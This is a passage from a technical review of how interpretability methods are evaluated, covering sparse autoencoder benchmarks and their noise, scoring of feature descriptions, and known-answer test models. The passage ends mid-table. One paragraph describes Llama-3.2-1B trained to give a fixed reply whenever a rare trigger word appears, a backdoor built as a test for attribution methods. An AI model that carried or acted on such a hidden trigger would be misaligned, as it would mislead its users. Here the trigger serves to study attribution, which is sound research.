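SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

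If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.9, SCR is 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N features most important for one class, then compares how much accuracy that class's classifier loses with the average loss for the other classes' classifiers. If the classifier for "dentist" loses 12 points and the classifiers for other professions lose 2 on average, TPP is 0.10.

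RAVEL edits facts by, for example, copying the strengths of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still gives its language as French (the isolation score). The combined score is the average of the two. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature in words and another uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature.

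The best design depended on the score. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. On Gemma-2-2B, they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on several other scores, including SCR. Their advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for a fair test, and they rely mainly on the Gemma results.

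### One SAE scored five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), SAEBench co-author Chanin audited these five scores and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The simplest test was to run each evaluation five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Noise as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
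|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

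The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be reseed noise. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2 × s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, and 2.78 × √2 is about 3.93. For sparse probing with k = 1, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so a gap between scores of 0.72 and 0.75 could be reseed noise. For TPP at its standard setting of N = 10, which has 39% noise, the threshold is 0.039, larger than the mean score of 0.025.

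By Chanin's formula, averaging several runs lowers the threshold to about 2.3 standard deviations with three runs per SAE and 1.5 with five, although the paper's text gives 1.6 and 1.0. The formula assumes that the two SAEs get independent seeds. If both use the same seed, they share the same sample of texts, and part of the noise may cancel.

RAVEL's score has low noise because its two components, cause and isolation, offset each other. Their standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018, so if they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is 0.001, so a run that changes the target fact more successfully must also disturb the other facts more, by almost the same amount.

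### Scoring SAEs as they train

For the next test, Chanin trained new SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. One set had four clearly different SAEs, which used BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with 50 or 100 active features per token and were trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's combined score improved with training, but TPP and SCR often got worse. With 50 or more features removed, both declined for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of N = 10, SCR also declined on the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

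Chanin takes a steady decline as a sign that the score measures something other than quality. That is plausible, but longer training could also spread a concept over more features, which SCR and TPP are meant to penalize.

The other set was closer to the comparisons that SAE designers usually make. It had four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many dictionary sizes the training software sampled at each step, and Chanin trained each from three seeds. The analysis split the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, differences between training seeds and fluctuations between checkpoints. If a score were pure noise, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of the variants accounting for more than 20% of its variation.

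Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Three of them measure reconstruction in nearly the same way, and one is the share of features that ever activate. The others are RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5. Sae-probes did not pass with k = 2, 10 or 16. Under nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, the best variant was different for each training seed.

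This result doesn't necessarily count against the scores. The four variants may have equally good features, in which case a good score should be about the same for all of them. The variants do differ in reconstruction, and their ranking was the same for all three seeds, but as the artificial data showed, better reconstruction is weak evidence of better features.

Chanin also checked whether the scores ranked SAEs consistently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs, but 0.08 for the four similar variants. On the similar variants, even two versions of sparse probing, k = 1 and k = 10, had a correlation of −0.4, although four SAEs are too few for a precise figure.

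### Scoring SAEs against known features

To compare the scores with actual quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Quality is how closely an SAE's directions match those of the known features when paired one to one. The test leaves out automated interpretation, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

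Each SAE could learn only 4,096 features, and Chanin assumed that these would be the most frequent ones. The rarer features served as a control, since a score computed on features that an SAE hasn't learned shouldn't track the SAE's quality.

| Score | Correlation with quality, frequent features | Correlation with quality, rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 16, single features | 0.49 | 0.19 |
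| Sparse probing, k = 16, combinations of features | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | not possible |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | not possible |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. On single features with k = 16, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their match with the known directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

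SCR rose with SAE quality at its standard setting but fell with quality when the software removed a large number of features (N). Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the known features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The reversal suggests that SCR's decline during training comes from a flaw in the score, at least for large N. The case against TPP is less clear. At N = 500, it correlates at 0.60 with how well the directions match, but at −0.49 with how accurately the features activate, Chanin's other measure of quality.

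On three altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this spread too large to come from the random choice of tasks. But only five SAEs were trained on each version, and samples that small can easily produce correlations this far apart.

Tests on deliberately damaged SAEs exposed a weakness in the better scores. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working Gemma SAE, so that every feature still activated on the same texts but pointed in another feature's direction. A second damaged SAE had random weights and the same number of active features.

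| Score | Working SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing, automated interpretation and sae-probes depend only on when features activate, so they can't detect that the directions are wrong. Someone who wants to steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations therefore couldn't rely on these scores to reveal the problem. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, despite their other faults.

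The audit only partly covers other language models. Chanin repeated the five-seed test on a smaller Gemma SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The same scores were generally the least or most noisy, but the amount of noise differed. TPP with N = 50 had 23% noise on the main SAE, 7% on GPT-2 and 6% on Llama, while SCR with N = 500 had 6% on the main SAE and 27% on GPT-2. RAVEL ran only on Gemma because SAEBench has no RAVEL prompts for other models. The training test used only Gemma-2-2B, so it is unknown whether SCR and TPP also decline during training on other models.

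### Large differences still show

Chanin advises against SCR and TPP but still recommends reporting both kinds of probing, RAVEL's combined score and automated interpretation. On the four clearly different SAEs, the differences in sae-probes scores were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints. For automated interpretation, the ratio was only 1.8. The sae-probes benchmark probably does better because it uses more datasets and fits its classifiers more carefully, and both changes could improve other metrics.

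Karvonen and colleagues make a similar defence of SAEBench. They report that Matryoshka designs beat the others by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, a gap much larger than the noise. But SCR is one of the two scores rejected in the audit, and Chanin did not test the absorption score. Karvonen and colleagues offer stronger evidence in their comparison with simpler methods, where SAE features were clearly easier to describe than neurons or principal components, as measured by automated interpretation.

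### SAEs with random parts

A good score should also separate a trained SAE from one that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In the variant closest to full training, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

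| Score | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs were much less random than the description suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint still allows substantial learning. The encoder, which determines when features activate, was also free to learn.

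When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. Sparse probing scores differed least between the SAEs. With 225 active features per token, the SAE with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs.

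Karvonen and colleagues had randomized the language model instead. SAEs trained on a working Pythia-1B did much better on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs trained on an untrained copy, but only slightly better on automated interpretation. On TPP, the untrained copy scored higher. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because TPP measures changes in accuracy and the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on an untrained model.

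### How to score a description in words

Automated interpretation needs a closer look, because people also use it to judge single features. The model that writes the description (the explainer) sees texts that strongly activate the feature, and might write "words expressing kindness". The second model (the judge) sees only that description and takes a test on new passages. The common tests are:

- simulation, where the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths
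- detection, where the judge decides whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage
- fuzzing, where some tokens are marked and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description
- purity, where the judge labels how well passages fit the description, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages also activate the feature most

SAEBench uses detection, giving the judge ten random passages and four that activate the feature. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. The SAE with random weights scored 0.694, about the same as that judge, and the working SAE's 0.790 is only about 0.08 higher than that judge's score.

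van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score depends on incidental choices. They scored about 250 features per experiment on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their reliability measure is

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

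The value is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. It is about 0 if lasting differences between features explain none of the variation, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the value for Pythia before the slash and for Apertus after it.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
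| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description has little effect on most tests, but drawing a new random sample of passages changes the ranking of features almost completely. For every test except fuzzing, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Some dependence on the source of the text is reasonable, because a feature for program code rarely activates on Wikipedia articles, but this doesn't explain differences between samples from the same source.

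The 0.5% noise that Chanin found for automated interpretation is for an average over 1,000 features, where most of the noise in single features cancels out, so it does not contradict these results. Averages were fairly steady in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments too. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. The average simulation score ranged more widely, from 0.567 to 0.705.

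van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices of procedure add more variance than the design of the SAE does, so comparisons between papers may reflect procedure. For single features the evidence is strong. For averages it is weaker, because much of that variance disappears when a paper averages hundreds of features. The direction of the differences is still a concern. On Pythia, Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

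### Passing the test without reading the description

Changing the procedure can't reveal a flaw that every version shares. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws in the test passages, including passages stored by Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their descriptions.

In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the number of marked tokens reveals the correct answer. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak. In the other passages, it marks random tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages. More tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the peak, so the other passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

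Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, ignoring the description and the text. The rule was given how many marks the wrong passages carry, and it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969 over 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges. This version's result on a small set of 27 Gemma tests was unclear.

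The judges may not have used the shortcut, though. When Chen redrew the marks so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern, the counting rule dropped to 0.499, no better than guessing, but the Llama judge's accuracy changed by only 0.001. A high fuzzing score on the original passages is still weak evidence that a description is good, but Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so this shortcut can't affect it.

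Simulation had a similar problem, because Neuronpedia cuts its passages around the point of strongest activation. The peak fell on the middle token in 91% of the activating passages, and always predicting a peak there gave a correlation of 0.73. Chen cut new passages at random positions, which reduced that rule's correlation to 0.003. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore carry information, but measuring it requires passages in which the peak's position is unpredictable.

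### When an agent writes the explanation

Newer systems run their own experiments rather than only describing features from a fixed set of examples. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to work out what each component does in six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it made 6,382 tool calls. GPT-5 then matched its explanations to the published ones.

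The agent came fairly close to the human results, but overall no closer than a much simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or comparing final answers misses what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second view because their scores give no credit for testing and revising a hypothesis.

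The published findings are also an unreliable answer key. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent could lose points for describing the head accurately.

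The agent may also have known the answers beforehand. Without any experiments, Claude listed the components of GPT-2's well-known indirect-object circuit and their roles, and GPT-5 showed signs of remembering it too. To see whether Claude relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, and then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude didn't answer from memory alone, but its steady accuracy before that could have come from remembering the circuit or from finding the pattern despite the noise.

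Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative score that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change is the distance between the two heads, and a good grouping puts nearby heads together. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Random groupings scored between −0.18 and −0.28 on the five tasks tested, and the human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the human ones, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.74 across tasks. It was lowest for the indirect-object task on Pythia-160M and highest for the same task on GPT-2, so even this score's relationship to human agreement can differ between language models on the same task.

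## Do test models with known answers solve the problem?

Most of the scores so far are proxies, used because nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing the network or its training data so that the correct explanation is known from the design. They can then check each method's answer against it, as Chanin did with artificial SAE features. The results help someone choose a method only if they also hold for networks that weren't built as tests.

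### Networks with hand-set weights

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) based *XAI-Units* on unit tests, which software engineers use to check one behaviour at a time. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one behaviour, such as ignoring certain inputs.

In the "conflicting features" test, one input can cancel another. A medical model might treat a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A minimal network of this kind is

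M(x, c) = ReLU(x − 10c)

where x lies between 0 and 5, and c is 1 if the cancelling feature is present and 0 if not. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 0. The benchmark finds the expected attributions by switching off c first and then x:

expected for c = M(2, 1) − M(2, 0) = 0 − 2 = −2

expected for x = M(2, 0) − M(0, 0) = 2 − 0 = 2

Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as its reference input, returns 0 for both. The value inside the ReLU is negative all along the path, so the slope is always zero. The average squared error is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.

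Shapley value sampling adds the features in random orders and averages each feature's effect. If x comes first, it raises the output to 2 and c then lowers it to 0. If c comes first, neither feature changes the output. The averages are 1 for x and −1 for c, with an error of 1.

The table shows the published errors on five tests, where 0 is perfect. All the methods did well on a sixth test, a plain weighted sum.

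| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical AND | Ignored inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.9 |
| Gradient×input | 0.175 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0 |

Some of these failures depend on a convention, the order in which a test switches off features. If the conflict test switched off x before c, the expected attributions would both be 0, and Integrated Gradients would be exactly right. The interaction test, in which a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a number, switches off the number first, so its expected answer gives the number all the credit. Shapley value sampling scores lower because it splits the credit between the two features. Even when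 every weight in a network is known, the correct explanation can still depend on the convention.

DeepLIFT's failure is a clearer case, because an input the model ignores should get no credit. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, which applies a normalization step to the output probabilities, although DeepLIFT was designed to apply it to the raw scores. Moving the step there reduced the error to 0.

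### Tests that check a pattern instead of a number

A benchmark can avoid disputed conventions by testing only what every reasonable explanation should have in common. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collects 22 such functional tests from earlier papers. In one, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play the same role, so a method passes if it gives them equal importance, whatever the value. A companion test adds 10 to the output for a cough, so the method must rank the cough higher. A method that scored all features equally would pass the first test but fail the second.

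None of the more than 16 methods passed every test. The median method failed 17.6% of the tests that applied to it and partly failed another 38.7%. Belaid and colleagues ran each method once with its default settings because many users do the same. Some failures may therefore come from poor defaults or random variation.

### Generated tables

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, controlled the data and trained the network normally. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, draws table columns from a known distribution, for example a bell curve with a chosen correlation ρ between columns. It then computes the label from the columns with a known formula and trains a model on the resulting data.

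Because the data's distribution is known, XAI-Bench can calculate which values are plausible for a missing column given the other columns, and so avoid impossible rows. It can also calculate exact Shapley values.

The metrics still disagreed. On one neural network with ρ = 0.5, breakDown ranked first of seven methods on one faithfulness metric and last on agreement with the exact Shapley values. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated columns, ranked first on three of the five metrics.

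Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Faithfulness scores fell as the correlation rose. On data with a linear formula, most methods scored above 0.9 at ρ = 0, but LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to similar training examples, beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Having more features also lowered the scores, especially LIME's. Alkhonini and Fkih conclude that a sound comparison needs several random seeds.

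Correlation may affect the scores partly because of how removing a feature is defined. Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At x₁ = 2, the expected value of x₂ is 1.8. If x₂ is in fact 1.8, replacing it with its expected value given x₁ changes nothing, so the correct attribution under the faithfulness score is 0. Yet x₂ adds 1.8 to the output, and a method that reports this contribution scores lower even though it describes the network correctly. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that ignores the correlation, and recommend it for questions about the model rather than the data.

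### Birds with removable parts

For images, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, showing whatever was behind it instead of leaving a grey hole. Half the training images also had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

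The drop in the species' score when a part disappears is that part's true importance. The correctness score compares these drops with the total attribution on each part:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (Spearman correlation)

so 0.5 is what random attributions would get. Two further scores test whether an explanation finds the parts that decide the answer, and whether explanations for two species highlight the right parts for each. The table gives the average of all three. RISE hides random regions of the image many times and averages the results.

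| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient×input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The order of the methods depends on the network even when the answers are measured. The Spearman correlations between the columns are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Retraining probably doesn't explain these differences, because it changed the average score by at most 0.039 for the two methods that Hesse and colleagues checked. On ResNet-50, correctness was 0.53 to 0.59 for all five methods, barely better than chance.

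*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) turned the birds into silhouettes and the silhouettes' outlines into time series, and added a generated table with three columns. Measured by overlap with the true importance, where 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT tied for the highest score on silhouettes, with only 0.38. RISE scored highest on time series, with 0.52, and the plain gradient scored highest on the table, with 0.98.

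The last result follows almost entirely from defining a column's true importance as the change in output when its value drops by one of 100 small steps, which is nearly the slope. OpenXAI favoured the gradient in a similar way. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also compares methods on tables under controlled conditions and reports that no method was best under every condition.

### Language models trained around a circuit

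Hand-set weights are less convincing for transformers. A tool called Tracr can compile a short program into a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow Tracr's circuits. They assigned each part of the compiled model to a part of a larger, untrained one, then trained the larger model to meet three demands:

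- It must give the right output.
- When the software replaces the signal in an assigned part with the signal from another input, the output must change just as it does in the compiled model.
- When the software does the same to an unassigned part, the output must stay the same.

The third requirement was new. Without it, parts of the model outside the intended circuit also affected the output, so that circuit was not a correct answer to test against. Training continued until the models passed every swap test on held-out data. Their weights looked much more like those of ordinary transformers than the weights of Tracr models did.

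Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter, did best overall, although its lead over EAP with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits people had found by hand, rated ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal.

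The circuits are known only with respect to the swaps used in training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced signals with zeros, parts outside the circuit also affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

### Known data, unknown model

Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the label, but a trained network may use others. Lee and colleagues also made images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, explanations of a convolutional network put about 95% of the attribution on the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure fell to about 52%, because the network had learned to use the background as a shortcut. A benchmark that treated the shape as the only right answer would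 have penalized the explanation methods for showing that the network used the background.

A feature unrelated to the label can also be useful to a network. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the signal. The second reading alone contains no information about the signal, but the model cannot remove the noise without it.

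Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) found in *XAI-TRIS* that popular methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detection on three network designs. The methods also assigned importance to features with no statistical relationship to the label. If the networks used such features to cancel noise, some of that importance was correctly assigned.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish correct answers about the data from correct answers about the model, and choose the second. FunnyBirds' correctness score also uses answers about the model. It measures how each network responds when a part is removed, so a network's reliance on a shortcut can't make the answer key wrong. But removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks need not treat parts separately.

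### What a failure on a simple case shows

Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method. InterpBench's models are tiny and run one algorithm each, whereas a language model does many things at once with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, clean model won't find one in a large language model.

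The reply works only if the test model is easier in every way, and two results suggest that it may not be. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to pass every swap. These small gradients may be why plain EAP failed. Ordinary models needn't have this problem, and EAP did well on several of them in MIB.

In the other case, the conflict test, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On these networks, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, the lowest of the seven methods tested, counting a second version of LIME. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the slope is rarely exactly zero.

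A failure is still informative, because one counterexample refutes a claim such as "this method always detects cancelled features". It also reveals a condition to look for, in this case slopes that vanish when features conflict. Researchers can't tell from the toy network how often this condition occurs in a real one.

### Do the rankings predict anything about ordinary models?

XAI-Units, XAI-Bench, FunnyBirds and InterpBench don't report how well their rankings of methods match rankings on ordinary models trained on real data. Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", but give no correlation. Liu and colleagues imitated a real dataset on wine quality and found that models trained on the real and imitation data received similar explanations, which doesn't show whether methods would rank the same on both. Gupta and colleagues compared their models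 with ordinarily trained ones, but used only one method, ACDC.

The scores in XAI-Units allow a partial test of whether method rankings carry over from networks with hand-set weights to trained networks on the same artificial task. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published averages for seven methods, is 0.83 for logical AND, 0.79 for logical OR, 0.52 for conflicts and 0.48 for interactions. These figures may understate the agreement, because Lee and colleagues scored the methods on trained networks against the answers for the intended formula, which the networks had learned only approximately.

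They also came closer to a realistic model by training Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to give a fixed reply whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt. One version still answered 51% of school mathematics questions correctly, while a second, trained harder on the trigger, answered only 8% correctly. Both always responded to the trigger, and five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both. But the best method, which removes one piece of text at a time, put all its positive attribution on the trigger in the second version and scored only 0.078 on the first. The first version may have relied on more of the prompt, in which case part of the lower score reflects accurate attribution.

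FunnyBirds used a similar score to the same team's later tests on photographs, so the two can be loosely compared. On VGG16, Grad-CAM scored highest for correctness on birds, in line with the photograph results. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored higher than Integrated Gradients on birds (0.70 against 0.65), whereas the photograph tests tended to favour Integrated Gradients on low-scoring networks like this one. The two studies used different reference images, so this difference is only weak evidence that the ranking of methods can change between birds and photographs.

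Real data can also make a method less dependable without changing its rank. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model. Its estimates were consistently good on generated tables but varied more in quality on real ones, whose columns were more skewed and had sparser correlations.

A full test would compare how methods rank on known-answer models and on ordinary ones, but this is circular. Ranking methods on an ordinary model requires a score such as deletion or ROAD, and known-answer models exist because those scores are unreliable. If the two rankings disagreed, either could be wrong. Adding one known behaviour to an otherwise ordinary model, as Lee and colleagues did with the trigger word, partly avoids this problem. The researcher knows the answer for that behaviour, and the rest of the model stays realistic.

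## Is there one right explanation for a benchmark to test?

A test with a known answer needs a single correct explanation, and some of the benchmarks described so far chose theirs by convention. In the conflict test, the expected attributions depended on which feature the benchmark switched off first. OpenXAI accepted a model's coefficients but not the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. If several explanations of one prediction can be correct, a benchmark that accepts only one partly ranks methods by the type of explanation they produce.

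### How often methods disagree about one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement between explanations. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that raw values could not be compared across methods.

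The team turned these answers into six measures. Four of them take the k most important features of each explanation and count how many match. Suppose two explanations of a loan decision have these top three features:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | age (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | debt (+) |

Feature agreement is 3/3 because both lists contain the same features. Sign agreement is 2/3 because debt changes sign. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only income keeps its position. Signed rank agreement is also 1/3 because only income keeps both its sign and its position. The other two measures are Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists. Spearman's correlation here compares two orders of features for one prediction, whereas in studies of transfer it compares two orders of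 methods.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to eight models and four datasets covering criminal-risk scores, credit applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network trained on the criminal-risk data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

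On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient×input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This split appeared on every model and measure, so random errors are unlikely to explain it.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of the criminal-risk network. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it disagreed with another method, and gradient×input 7% of the time. They often based their choices on the method's theory or publication date, a match with their intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. When asked how they resolve disagreements at work, seven of 14 people had personal rules, five had no answer and two used a metric. The paper describes the first two groups, 86% of responses, as having either arbitrary rules or no idea how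 to resolve the disagreements.

Later researchers tried to remove the disagreement by changing the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a penalty for differences between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ordered the same way rose from 56% to 79%, though the penalty covered neither method. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients agree best when the network's slope is constant, so the training may simply push the network towards a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement between methods doesn't make a model more interpretable.

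### One function, three correct answers

Methods can disagree even when none of them makes a mistake. Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = 6x₁ + x₂²

at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where the output is 21. Suppose that both features have an average of 1 in the data.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
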